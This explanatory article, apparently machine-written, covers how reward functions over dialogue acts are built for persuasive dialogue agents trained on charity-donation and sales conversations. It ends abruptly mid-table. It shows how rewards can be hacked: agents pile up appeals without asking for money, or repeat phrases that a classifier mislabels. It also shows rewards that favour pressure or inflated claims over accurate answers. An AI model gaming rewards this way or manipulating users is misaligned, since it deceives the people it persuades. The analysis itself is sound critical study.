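# Hand-designed rewards over dialogue acts for training persuasive dialogue agents

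## Dialogue acts, policies and rewards in a persuasive conversation

A persuasive dialogue agent is a computer program that talks with a person to change what that person believes or does. It might sell a product, encourage exercise or collect money for a charity. One way to build it is reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions, receives a number after each, and gradually learns to choose the actions that lead to the largest total. For conversation, designers often give the program a short list of moves, such as asking a question or proposing a donation, instead of having it choose among all possible sentences. They decide by hand how many points each move and each outcome earns, and the program learns from these points when to make each move.

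### The charity task

Much of the research on persuasive dialogue agents relies on one dataset, PersuasionForGood. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) built it for *Persuasion for Good* by recruiting 1,285 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and collecting 1,017 typed conversations between pairs of them. In each pair, one randomly chosen person had to persuade the other to donate part of their pay for the task to the charity Save the Children. The persuaders received strategy tips with sample sentences, while the persuadees knew only that they would be talking about a charity. Both had to complete at least ten turns, and then each privately entered how much to donate.

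Of the 1,017 persuadees, 545 (54%) donated, and the mean donation was $0.35. If that mean includes those who gave nothing, donors gave an average of about $0.65.

The task is usually described as giving participants a $2 payment, which caps what they can donate. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, paid that sum when they replaced the human persuader with a chatbot, and Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, describe the original task the same way. It is less certain what the 2019 participants earned, because the two people in a sample dialogue that Wang and colleagues print treat $0.30 as the full reward. Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, relabelled the whole collection and count the same 545 donors, but they give a mean donation of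 $2.17. That mean is impossible under a $2 ceiling, while the $0.35 figure fits the task.

Persuadees also did not always give what they promised. In the 300 conversations that Wang and colleagues labelled by hand, 236 persuadees agreed to donate, but 88 of them gave nothing and 22 gave less than they had promised. An agent rewarded whenever a persuadee agrees would therefore earn points even when no donation follows.

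### From sentences to acts

A dialogue act is a label for what an utterance does in a conversation. In the sample dialogue, the persuader opens by asking whether the other person is interested in protecting children's rights, which is labelled a "source-related inquiry". The persuader then makes two credibility appeals by linking to the charity's website and saying that it helps children all over the world. A sentence about the daily violence that Syrian children face is an emotion appeal. When asked about any connection with the charity, the persuader says no, but adds that they mean to donate some of their own pay. This addition counts as self-modelling, which means setting an example for the persuadee to follow. The persuader only then asks for a small share of the persuadee's reward, which is a "proposition of donation".

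Most of these acts are persuasion strategies, meant to move the listener toward the persuader's goal. Greetings and thanks are exceptions. Wang and colleagues also excluded the proposition of donation from their strategies, reasoning that every persuader has to make it whatever the result. The label does not depend on the wording, so "Do you have kids?" and "Have you donated to charity before?" are the same act, a personal-related inquiry.

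### The conversation as a decision process

To train an agent on acts, a designer describes the conversation as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model for a series of choices whose results depend partly on chance. El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2012), in *Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management*, write it as five items, (S, A, T, R, γ):

- S is the set of states. A state s summarises the conversation so far. For the charity agent it might hold the user's last act, the number of turns gone by, and whether the agent has asked for money yet.
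- A is the set of actions, here the dialogue acts open to the agent.
- T holds the transition probabilities. P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that act a in state s leads to state s′. The user is the source of this chance, since nobody knows beforehand how a stranger will answer an emotion appeal.
- R is the reward function, the rule that gives the agent a number for each turn.
- γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards that come later.

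"Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and act, so the state has to include anything from the past that affects what happens next. If the state leaves out that the user has already refused twice, the agent cannot treat a third request differently from a first.

A policy, π, is the rule that picks an act for each state: π(s) = a. The quantity that training makes as large as possible, on average, is the return, the discounted sum of the rewards in a conversation:

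G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Suppose a designer gives the charity agent 0.2 points each time it uses a persuasion strategy, nothing for any other act, and one point for each dollar the user donates, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The 0.2 points are an act reward because they depend only on which act the agent used, regardless of its effect. The point per dollar is an outcome reward because it depends on what the user did. In this example, the agent speaks four times and the user then donates $1.

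| Turn | Agent's act | Reward | Discount | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Greeting | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Credibility appeal | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.180 |
| 3 | Emotion appeal | 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.162 |
| 4 | Proposition of donation; the user gives $1 | 1 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| | Return | | | 1.071 |

If the user had refused, the return would have been 0.342, all from the two appeals. If the agent had greeted the user, asked immediately and received the same dollar on the second turn, the return would have been 0.9. The charity would have received the same amount and the user would have spent less time, but the return would have been lower than in the original conversation.

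A return belongs to one finished conversation. To choose an act, the agent needs an average over all the conversations that might follow, and this average is the Q-value of the act. Singh, Litman and colleagues (2002), in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, who trained a telephone system called NJFun to suggest things to do in New Jersey, compute it with a recursive equation:

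Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum over the acts a′ available there. In words, an act is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best continuation, weighted by how likely each continuation is. Singh and colleagues estimated the probabilities by counting: the number of times the system was in state s, took act a and arrived in s′, divided by the number of times it took a in s. (They also found that reasonable choices of γ made no difference to the policy that NJFun learned, and set it to 1.)

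Suppose the charity agent's chance of getting a $1 donation, estimated from such counts, is 40% if it asks now and 42% if it makes an emotion appeal first and asks on the next turn. The conversation ends when the user answers. Asking now is worth 0.40. With a reward of 0.2 for the appeal and a discount factor of 0.9, appealing first is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.42 = 0.578, so the best policy is to appeal first. Without the act reward, appealing first is worth only 0.378, and the best policy is to ask now. The act reward therefore changes how the agent treats users, even though the users are identical in both cases.

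### Choosing the act and finding the words

The charity chatbot built by Shi, Zhang and colleagues uses separate modules to choose dialogue acts and to write sentences. The first module classifies the user's sentence as one of 14 acts, such as asking for information about the charity. The second, the dialogue manager, contains the policy and picks the agent's next act, in this case giving that information. The third puts the act into words. The researchers wrote the policy by hand, with the appeals in a fixed order. Once a user agrees to donate, the agent asks how much, then asks for more, then confirms. In one printed conversation, the user goes from $1 to $2 when asked for more. Across the whole study, 45% of the 790 participants donated, compared with the 54% that human persuaders had achieved.

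The modules before and after the policy limit what it can do. The chatbot's first module labelled 62% of test sentences correctly, and 84% after the researchers added hand-written rules. When a label is wrong, the policy responds to something the user did not say. One participant complained that the chatbot did not accept an answer and kept asking, and Shi and colleagues suggested that this kind of error may have been the cause.

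The wording can also be wrong even when the act is unobjectionable. The chatbot took its questions from templates but retrieved its appeals from the human conversations, so in the printed example it talks about what it would do if it were raising its kids in Syria, as though it had children.

Language models have since taken over the writing, but some of the newest systems still choose the act separately. *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026) prompts the model to analyse the conversation, name a strategy and then generate a reply from it. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) keeps a learned policy for choosing the strategy and includes an estimate of the user's personality in the state. Chen and colleagues skip such training and have an off-the-shelf model reason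 in private, then send its next utterance as a tool call, the format such models use to operate other software. With one of the two models they tried, this raised the mean donation from $0.68 to $0.76, but the donors were simulated and more than nine in ten gave something under either arrangement, whereas real people are much harder to persuade.

Designers have practical reasons to keep the layer of dialogue acts. Using a small set of acts makes learning more manageable, because the number of possible policies grows quickly with the number of choices. NJFun decided only how much initiative to leave to the caller and whether to confirm what it had heard, yet it had 2⁴² possible policies, about 4.4 trillion. If the actions were whole sentences, an agent would almost never try the same action twice in the same state, so the counting method above would have almost no repeated trials to count.

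People can also read acts. A designer can print the policy as a table and see that the agent, say, answers every refusal with an emotion appeal. An analyst can count acts across a thousand conversations and set them against the results, as Petrova and colleagues did when they found that 33% of persuadees donated in conversations containing a guilt appeal and 56% in the rest. (That is a correlation. Persuaders may turn to guilt when they are already losing.)

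A designer can also forbid particular acts. Singh and colleagues had NJFun try actions at random on human callers during training, which was tolerable only because they had first restricted each state to actions that would make sense to the caller. Similarly, a charity that objects to guilt appeals can remove that act from the list, and the policy then cannot choose it, whatever the reward. But the ban applies only to the act's label. The label "credibility appeal" covers both true and invented statements about the charity, and the module that writes the sentences can still produce a guilt appeal under another label.

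### Whose goal the reward stands for

Most early work on learned dialogue policies concerned task-oriented dialogue, in which the user wants something definite, such as a bus time or a restaurant, and the system helps to find it. Rojas-Barahona (2021), in *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?*, gives the most common hand-written reward for these systems: −1 for every turn, plus 20 at the end if the system provided the right information. For a conversation of T turns,

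R = −T + 20 if the task succeeds, and R = −T if it fails.

An eight-turn call scores 12 if it finds the right bus and −8 if it does not. Both parts of the formula reflect something the caller wants, the right bus and a short call, but only roughly. When Rojas-Barahona replaced the +20 for success with a prediction of how good the interaction had been, task success on the harder version of a bus-timetable task rose from 81% to 97% in simulation. In restaurant search, for which the predictor had no training data, success was 44%, compared with 99% using the original formula. Both results concern how best to measure a goal that the system and user share.

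Persuasion has no such shared goal to measure. Shi, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Refine and Imitate*, call it a non-collaborative task because the user and the system want different things. The rewards are based on the system's goal. In *Causal Discovery and Counterfactual Reasoning to Optimize Persuasive Dialogue Policies* (2025), for example, the reward is the predicted size of the donation. If a designer applied the bus formula to the charity agent and defined success as a donation, a user who listened for six turns, thought about it and declined would produce a score of −6, the same as a failed six-turn search for a bus. But unlike the bus caller, the person who declined may have got the result they wanted.

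The agent can succeed without the user losing. Wang and colleagues chose the donation task because persuasion in it benefits children, and many people are glad to have donated. But a reward based only on donations does not depend on whether they are glad. A dollar from a willing donor earns the agent the same reward as a dollar from someone who could not find a way to end the conversation.

El Asri and colleagues quote an earlier description of the reward function as "the most hand-crafted aspect" of reinforcement learning. Reward misspecification is a gap between what the reward function scores and what its designer wanted. The four-turn example has such a gap because the designer wanted donations, but the function also rewards appeals that bring in none.

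Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the reward through such a gap without serving the intended goal. With the points in that example, an agent that greeted the user and then made nine appeals without ever asking for money would get a return of 1.10 over ten turns, more than the 1.07 for the conversation that brought in a dollar.

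## Choosing the acts and labelling them

To give 0.2 points for an appeal, a designer first needs a list of the acts the agent can perform and a program that recognises each act in a sentence. Researchers usually get the list by reading conversations between people and naming the acts they find.

Wang and colleagues developed their categories from theories of persuasion and ten of their charity conversations. Four research assistants labelled the ten independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions, then practised twice on five more conversations. By then their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was above 0.70 for every category, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Each assistant then worked alone. They labelled sentences rather than whole turns because half the turns contained more than two sentences with different purposes.

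They ended up with ten persuasion strategies and 4,313 labelled sentences, 1,737 of which contained no strategy. The examples below are theirs, except the one for foot-in-the-door, which comes from *Seamlessly Integrating Factual Information and Social Content with Persuasive Dialogue* (2022). In that paper, Chen, Shi and colleagues trained a language model to write sentences for a given act.

| Strategy | Sentences | Example |
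|---|---|---|
| Credibility appeal | 779 | "And the charity is highly rated with many positive rewards." |
| Donation information | 362 | "Your donation will be directly deducted from your task payment." |
| Logical appeal | 325 | "You should feel proud of the decision you have made today." |
| Emotion appeal | 237 | "This should make you mad and want to help." |
| Task-related inquiry | 180 | "What do you think of the charity?" |
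| Source-related inquiry | 167 | "Have you heard of Save the Children?" |
| Personal-related inquiry | 151 | "Have you donated to charity before?" |
| Self-modelling | 150 | "I will match your donation." |
| Foot-in-the-door | 134 | "Every little bit helps. Even a small amount!" |
| Personal story | 91 | "My brother and I replaced birthday gifts with charity donations a few years ago." |

Some of these labels fit loosely. Telling someone to feel proud is an odd example of a logical appeal. Foot-in-the-door means making a small request and then a larger one once the person agrees, but the label applies to a single sentence, which can contain only one of the two requests.

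### Coarse lists and fine lists

A designer can also build acts by combining simpler labels. Hiraoka, Neubig and colleagues (2014) did this for an agent that sells cameras in *Reinforcement Learning of Cooperative Persuasive Dialogue Policies using Framing*. Their data came from 34 role-played conversations in which experienced salespeople tried to sell customers camera A, one of five cameras. Each of the agent's acts pairs a general act, such as informing or answering, with a framing. A framing describes one camera in emotionally charged words, either positive or negative. There are eleven options, a positive and a negative framing for each of the five cameras plus "no framing", so the nine general acts give 99 pairs.

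Hiraoka and colleagues then dropped every pair that made up less than 0.5% of the salespeople's acts, which left 13. They had tried ten cut-offs and chose the one that gave about as many acts as an earlier study had used.

Cameras C and D were unpopular and seldom came up, so after the cut the agent cannot praise either of them, even to a customer whom camera C would suit best. The only negative framing left is of camera A, the one the agent is supposed to sell. Pruning by frequency keeps the agent away from acts for which it has almost no data, but it also limits the agent to what the salespeople often did, whether or not that was effective or good for the customer.

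*Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* uses a much longer list for the charity task, with 27 labels for the persuader and 23 for the persuadee. Zeng, Dong and colleagues (2025) describe the same list in *Generative Framework for Personalized Persuasion*. The persuader's labels are the ten strategies in the table plus 17 non-persuasive acts, such as greeting or thanking. The persuadee's labels include agreeing to donate and asking about the charity.

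*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) uses a coarse set of six moves for debate-like conversations: claim, since (a claim with reasons, in reply to a challenge), why, question, concede and retract. With this set, the charity agent could choose to make a claim, but not whether the claim is about the charity's ratings or about starving children.

The more acts the agent can choose from, the less often it tries each one. Suppose the charity agent practises on 1,000 conversations, taking five turns in each, and its state can take 20 values. If it tries acts evenly, it tries each act about 42 times in each state when there are six acts, but only about nine times when there are 27. A neural network can apply what it learns in one state to similar states, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

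Short lists hide differences that matter. Wang and colleagues put four things under "emotion appeal": telling stories, and arousing empathy, anger or guilt. A charity using their list cannot ban guilt appeals without banning the other emotion appeals too. Petrova and colleagues used 41 strategies in 11 categories, with a separate label for guilt. The link between guilt and fewer donations appeared only when they analysed individual strategies. None of the 11 categories had a statistically significant link with donations. Petrova and colleagues point out that the conversations are long and mix many strategies, so whether a category appears is a coarse signal. The category that includes guilt, for example, appeared in 72% of them. Their finer list also separates an offer to match the user's donation, which they call reciprocity, from the persuader announcing a gift of their own. In the table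 above, both are self-modelling. Conversations with reciprocity ended in a donation 72% of the time, against 52% for the rest, but it is possible that persuaders offered to match a gift only after the user had shown interest.

### How a program labels a sentence

The program that assigns labels is a classifier. It turns a sentence, often together with what came just before, into a list of numbers, and from these it computes a score l for each label. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities:

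p(label i) = exp(lᵢ) / Σ exp(lⱼ)

The sum runs over all the labels. Wang and colleagues use the sentence "Even five cents can help save children's life" to show how foot-in-the-door can look like a logical appeal. If its scores were 2.0 for logical appeal, 1.5 for foot-in-the-door and 0 for credibility appeal, with no other labels, the probabilities would be 57%, 35% and 8%. Systems like the one Zeng and colleagues built keep only the most probable label, so the policy would receive "logical appeal" and no information about how close the choice was.

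Accuracy is the share of sentences that get the right label. It can flatter a classifier when some labels are common, since one that always answered "no strategy" would be right on 40% of Wang and colleagues' sentences. Researchers therefore also report F1, which combines precision (of the sentences given a label, how many deserve it) with recall (of the sentences that deserve it, how many got it):

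F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of this figure over all labels, so that rare labels count as much as common ones.

Wang and colleagues' first classifier reached 74.8% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.596 on the ten strategies plus "no strategy". Shi and colleagues used GPT-2, an early language model, for *Refine and Imitate* and got an F1 of 0.66 for the system's acts and 0.62 for the user's. The 2026 personality-aware system uses a newer model, DeBERTa, with a reported accuracy of 68.3% and macro-F1 of about 0.65 on its longer lists.

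Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a much higher accuracy of 92.3%, using GPT-2 on the same 300 conversations and 50 labels. The two papers share three authors and both use five-fold cross-validation (training on four fifths of the data, testing on the rest, and rotating), but neither explains the difference. Zeng and colleagues also report that sentences with the same predicted label are about as similar to each other as sentences with the same human label. This doesn't show that the predicted labels are correct, because a classifier could group similar sentences together and still give a group the wrong label. The lower figure is safer to plan with because it is closer to everyone else's results.

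If the classifier is right 68.3% of the time and its errors are independent, it will label five user turns in a row correctly in only 15% of conversations. Some errors also affect later turns, because the agent in *Refine and Imitate* keeps a profile of the user. If the agent proposes a donation and the classifier labels the reply as a refusal, the profile records that the user does not want to donate. Later sentences that contradict the profile count as inconsistent. One wrong label can therefore make the agent treat a willing donor as unwilling, or the reverse, for several turns.

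Classifier errors can also affect the agent's wording. Chen and colleagues found that their language model often wrote sentences that did not match the planned act, so during training they penalised it whenever the classifier's label for a sentence differed from the plan. The model was therefore learning to write what this classifier, with its F1 of 0.66, would label as, say, an emotion appeal.

### Language models as labellers

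Many researchers now skip the training and describe the labels to a large language model instead. The reported accuracy is often high. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), ChatGPT-4o labelled the strategies in donation conversations and two other scenarios, and an author who checked 210 of the labels found 88% accuracy. In a study by Petrova and colleagues, an expert confirmed 84 of 100 labels. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) reports a lower accuracy of 73.3%, based on an author's review of GPT-4.1's labels on 100 messages.

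In each of these checks, a person reviewed labels that the model had already assigned, and a plausible label is easy to accept. Models look less accurate when their labels are compared with ones that people made independently. When Petrova and colleagues compared their main model with Wang and colleagues' human labels, they had to merge both lists into three classes (appeal, inquiry and neither), and macro-F1 was still only 0.70. In *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026), two small GPT models had to find every high-level strategy in a sentence, and their macro-F1 was between 0.21 and 0.29. Performance can fall that far, but these were different languages and a harder task, so the result does not predict how well a model would label charity conversations.

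Petrova and colleagues also had three models label the same 10,600 turns. Each pair of models agreed fairly well on whether a turn was persuasion or conversation management, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, on a scale like alpha's) of 0.66 to 0.75. They agreed less well on the 41 strategies, with a kappa of 0.38 to 0.54. One model found guilt appeals in 104 conversations and the other two in 35 and 36, while all three agreed on only 16. A designer who wanted to penalise guilt would therefore penalise largely different conversations depending on the model used. Stronger models exist and may label better, but many of the disagreements are between neighbouring labels, such as emotional appeal and empathy appeal, and a stronger model can't resolve cases where the definitions don't say which label applies.

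### What label errors do to the reward

Suppose a turn containing a persuasion strategy earns 3 points and a plain turn 2, the values used in *Refine and Imitate*. The classifier detects 80% of true strategies but also flags 30% of plain turns as strategies. The average rewards are then:

- True strategy turn: 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8
- Plain turn: 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.3

The designer intended a gap of 1 point, but the agent gets 0.5. In general, the intended gap is multiplied by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, here 0.8 − 0.3. The agent still learns in the right direction, but more slowly. If the other variation in reward stays the same, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of trials the agent needs to tell the two kinds of turn apart.

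Raising the reward for a strategy from 3 points to 4 would restore the average gap. This would be a reasonable fix if the classifier's errors were random, but classifiers tend to make the same mistake on the same kind of sentence. If the classifier always mistakes a certain stock phrase for a strategy, then under the original reward a plain turn containing that phrase gets 3 points every time, while a real strategy gets 2.8 on average. An agent can then learn to get a high reward by repeating the phrase.

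None of the accuracy figures above gives these two rates directly. Wang and colleagues' classifier often mistook personal stories for emotion appeals, which lowers its accuracy but would not affect this reward, since both count as strategies. The same mistake would matter a great deal if the designer rewarded stories and banned emotion appeals. So a designer needs to measure the two rates for the distinction the reward uses.

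### What a label leaves out

Even a perfect classifier's label would not show whether a sentence is true, which matters for personal stories as much as for credibility appeals. One example of a personal story that Shi and colleagues highlight in *Refine and Imitate* is a sentence in which the agent mentions its daughter, although the agent has no daughter.

The label also doesn't record whether the act suits the person hearing it. Wang and colleagues found no overall link between emotion appeals and donating, but a positive one among more extroverted people. They warn against reading much into this, with only 252 people in the analysis. They also tested ten strategies against five personality traits, and 50 tests would produce two or three "significant" results by chance alone. The omission is clearer in Hiraoka and colleagues' camera-sales data, where annotators marked whether each piece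 of praise mentioned the feature the customer cared about most. In one example, a salesperson praises camera A's performance and size to a customer who cares about price. The agent's list of acts leaves out the annotators' mark, so praise counts as the same act whether or not it mentions the feature that matters most to the customer.

The labels also don't record pressure. A first polite request and a fourth one after three refusals are both a "proposition of donation". Wang and colleagues' list has a separate label for asking a donor to give more, but not for asking again after a refusal. Users disagree about how much pressure is right. Some people who talked to the agents in *Refine and Imitate* found the persuasion effective because the agent "was not pushy", while others complained that it "didn't push hard for a donation".

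These omissions may help explain why labels predict donations so poorly. When Petrova and colleagues tried to predict who would donate from the strategy categories alone, their model had a pseudo-R² of 0.015, where 0 means the predictors don't help. Adding the user's mood and interest during the conversation raised it to 0.082.

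## Writing the reward function

Once a designer has a list of acts and a classifier that recognises them, they write the formula that turns a conversation into points. Formulas for persuasive agents mostly add up four kinds of term. The first two, the act reward and the outcome reward, appeared in the four-turn example. The third is a user-side term, which depends on how the conversation went for the user, for instance how satisfied they were. The fourth is a quality penalty, which subtracts points for faults in the agent's language, such as repetition or excessive length.

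A designer of the charity agent might combine all four like this:

r = 0.2 × strategy + 1 × dollars donated + 0.5 × satisfaction − 0.5 × repetition

Here "strategy" and "repetition" are each 1 if the turn contains one and 0 if not, and satisfaction ranges from 0 to 1. The weights set how much of one term offsets a change in another. In this formula, an extra 50 cents offsets a user's satisfaction falling from 1 to 0, and three extra appeals slightly more than offset it.

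### When the points arrive

The agent can receive the act reward and the repetition penalty right after each turn, but the donation and the satisfaction rating come only after the conversation ends, so discounting shrinks those two most. The dollar in the four-turn example was worth 0.729 points, but on turn 10 it would be worth only 0.387.

Late rewards also slow down learning, because the agent gets a single number for ten or more acts, with no indication of which acts contributed to it. When Hiraoka and colleagues rewarded their camera-selling agent only at the end of each conversation, learning took much longer and the policy performed relatively badly. In their main design, a program predicts the outcome from the conversation so far, and the agent receives points based on that prediction after every turn.

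If the agent gets points for a prediction every turn, its total grows with the length of the conversation. At 0.5 points a turn, it gets 2.5 points over five turns and 5 over ten. A designer can avoid this by rewarding only the change in the prediction. If the predicted donation goes from $0.20 to $0.50 and then to $0.40, the agent gets 0.3 and then −0.1. Without discounting, these amounts add up to the last prediction minus the first, however long the conversation.

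### Scoring one reply at a time

Shi and colleagues avoided the timing problem in *Refine and Imitate* by scoring single replies. They took recorded charity conversations and, at each of the persuader's turns, had their language model write ten alternative replies. Each reply then received points:

- 10 for the reply that the human persuader actually gave
- 3 for an acceptable reply that contains a persuasion strategy
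- 2 for an acceptable reply without one
- −2 for a reply that repeats or contradicts something said earlier

They also took 3 points off replies longer than 50 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The conversation continued with the human's reply whatever the scores were.

A reply counts as repetitive if the words it shares with an earlier sentence make up at least half of all the different words in the two. The researchers made exceptions for useful repetition, such as repeating an unanswered question or giving information again at the user's request. The system keeps profiles of itself and the user, and a reply that contradicts either profile counts as inconsistent.

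The table scores five invented replies to a user who has just said they can't afford to donate today, assuming the length penalty is added to the other points.

| Reply | Reason for the score | Points | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No problem, have a good day." | The human persuader's reply | 10 | 1.81 |
| "Even fifty cents would help." | Acceptable, with a strategy | 3 | 0.10 |
| "I see. Thanks for telling me." | Acceptable, no strategy | 2 | −0.15 |
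| A 60-token story about a hungry child | Strategy, but too long (3 − 3) | 0 | −0.64 |
| "Thank you for your donation!" | Contradicts the refusal | −2 | −1.13 |

The last column shows normalised points, because Shi and colleagues normalise the points before training. The usual method subtracts the average, here 2.6, and divides by the standard deviation, here 4.08. Training then makes replies that score above zero more likely and those that score below zero less likely. The polite reply without a strategy gets 2 points, which is slightly below the average for this group, so training would make it less likely.

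Shi and colleagues gave the human reply 10 points to balance one human reply against ten generated ones. The human reply gets these points whatever it says, so the highest score in the table goes to a human reply in which the persuader gives up. The formula also has no reward for the outcome, so a human reply from a conversation that raised $2 gets the same score as one from a conversation that raised nothing.

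Another design from the same charity conversations adds empathy. Samad, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Empathetic Persuasion*, also gave 10 points to the human reply, but generated only two alternatives and scored them with a weighted sum:

R = 0.1 × repetition + 0.1 × consistency + 0.55 × emotion + 0.25 × persuasion

Consistency is the overlap in wording with the human reply. For the emotion term, a classifier assigns the generated reply a probability for each of 23 emotions. Let p be the probability of the emotion that the human reply expressed. The term is p minus twice the combined probability of all the other emotions:

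p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

The reply therefore earns points for emotion only if p is above two thirds. At p = 0.5, the term is −0.5 even if the classifier ranks the right emotion first. The persuasion term works the same way with strategy labels.

"Empathy" in this formula means expressing the emotion that the recorded persuader expressed, such as caring. No term depends on how the user feels. The repetition term measures similarity to the agent's previous reply and has a positive weight, so as printed it would reward repetition. Samad and colleagues describe it as a penalty, which suggests a missing minus sign. They also mention related work from 2022 by Mishra, Firdaus and Ekbal, who designed rewards for politeness in goal-oriented conversations.

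### Scoring what the user did

The camera-selling agent gets its points from the customer's satisfaction and decision, plus a term for how natural the conversation is. Hiraoka and colleagues give the three terms equal weight:

r = (satisfaction + persuasion success + naturalness) / 3

Satisfaction is a five-point rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Persuasion success is 1 if the customer chooses camera A and 0 otherwise. Naturalness is the probability of the latest exchange of acts, given the exchange before it. With naturalness at 0.1, the possible results include these:

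| Customer | Satisfaction | Success | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly satisfied, buys camera A | 1 | 1 | 0.700 |
| Neutral, buys camera A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.533 |
| Wholly dissatisfied, buys camera A | 0 | 1 | 0.367 |
| Wholly satisfied, does not buy it | 1 | 0 | 0.367 |
| Wholly dissatisfied, does not buy it | 0 | 0 | 0.033 |

A wholly dissatisfied buyer earns the agent the same reward as a wholly satisfied customer who doesn't buy, and a buyer who is even slightly satisfied earns it more. If selling camera A to the satisfied non-buyer lowered their rating from 5 to 2, the reward would still rise from 0.367 to 0.450.

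Hiraoka and colleagues call their agent cooperative because its reward includes the user's goal as well as the system's. They contrast it with a selfish agent, which is rewarded only for its own goal. But how cooperative the agent is depends on the reward's weights. If satisfaction counted double and the sum were divided by four, the dissatisfied buyer would score 0.275 and the satisfied non-buyer 0.525.

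The agent gets this reward every turn, so its total also depends on the length of the conversation. If the scores stay constant throughout and rewards aren't discounted, ten turns with a satisfied non-buyer earn 3.67 points, more than the 3.50 from five turns with a satisfied buyer. With a discount factor of 0.9, the non-buyer conversation earns 2.39 points and the buyer conversation earns 2.87.

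For the charity task, *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* combines what the user says with what the user gives:

r = 0.4 × agreement + 0.4 × donation − 0.2 × change of mind

The printed equation also uses the symbol for change of mind in its first term, which should be agreement according to the text. As printed, the two terms would combine into +0.2 × change of mind, and the agent would earn points when users withdrew their agreement.

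The researchers cap donations at $2, and they count a change of mind in both directions: agreeing and then not donating, or not agreeing and then donating. If agreement and change of mind are each 0 or 1 and the donation is in dollars, the formula gives:

| What the user does | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees and gives $1 | 0.4 + 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Agrees and gives nothing | 0.4 − 0.2 | 0.2 |
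| Declines but then gives $1 | 0.4 − 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Declines and gives nothing | 0 | 0 |

A broken promise scores higher than an honest refusal, even with the penalty. It also scores the same as a real dollar from someone who had first declined. (The real scale for agreement must be wider than 0 to 1, because the reported prediction errors are too large for that range. The exact scores would therefore differ.)

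### A language model as judge

Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *PersuaRL*, trained an agent to sell motor insurance. It has four helper models. One suggests a persuasion strategy, and the others identify the user's intent, key terms and sentiment. The learned policy chooses which helpers to consult before each reply, which gives 16 possible combinations, and another model writes the reply. The reward has five terms:

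R = 0.15R₁ + 0.15R₂ + 0.20R₃ + 0.15R₄ + 0.35R₅

R₁ is strategy consistency. A classifier reads the user's message and gives each of six strategies a probability P. S is the similarity between the agent's reply and the average example of a strategy. The formula adds up the similarities, weighted by the probabilities, and then adds a bonus for the closest match:

R₁ = Σ P(strategy) × S(strategy) + λ × max S(strategy)

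The bonus weight λ lies between 0.3 and 1. R₂, intent consistency, has the same form, with six user intents in place of the strategies. R₃ measures how similar the reply is to the conversation so far and to the user's latest message, which gets double weight. R₄ is 1 minus the share of words in common with the agent's previous reply. R₅ is a score from 1 to 5 given to the reply by Prometheus, a language model built for grading text.

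The first two terms are less direct than their names suggest because each applies labels meant for one speaker to the other. The strategy labels describe what agents say, but the classifier applies them to what the user says. Kirti and colleagues acknowledge this and call the term a soft signal. The intent labels describe what users say, but R₂ applies them to the agent's reply, so a reply can earn points by resembling a customer's question about price rather than an answer to it.

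The judge has the largest weight, and it follows instructions that people wrote. A reply gets a 3 if it identifies the customer's need but "only lists facts". The criteria for a 5 include that the reply "reframes the product as essential". Accuracy is not a criterion at any of the five levels.

Suppose a customer asks what roadside assistance covers. One reply lists what it covers and gets a 3 from the judge, while another makes the cover sound indispensable and gets a 5. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, these scores become 0.5 and 1. If both replies get 0.6 for R₁ and R₂, 0.7 for R₃ and 0.9 for R₄, the totals are:

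- Factual reply: 0.455 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.630
- Reply that makes the cover sound indispensable: 0.455 + 0.35 × 1 = 0.805

The factual reply could not close this gap by being more relevant. Even a perfect score for context would add only 0.06.

Kirti and colleagues also subtract penalties unrelated to the customer. The system loses 0.025 points for each helper it uses, up to 0.15 for using the same combination of helpers too often, and up to 0.15 for relying too much on any one helper. These penalties keep the system from using every helper each time or settling on one combination too early.

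As in *Refine and Imitate*, the agent is trained on recorded conversations, so no customer responds to its replies or decides whether to buy. The reward therefore has no term for the outcome and instead uses the judge's rating of how persuasive a reply sounds.

### Choosing the weights

Multiplying every weight and penalty by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, so only their ratios matter. Researchers have chosen these ratios in different ways. Hiraoka and colleagues made the weights equal. The personality-aware system uses weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, based on "empirical experience". Shi and colleagues chose the values that worked best on a validation set of conversations not used for training.

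Samad and colleagues and Kirti and colleagues each tried several combinations and kept the one with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. In both cases the test barely separated the candidates:

| Design | Weights | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Kirti and colleagues, chosen | Strategy 0.15, intent 0.15, context 0.20, non-repetition 0.15, judge 0.35 | 3.91723 |
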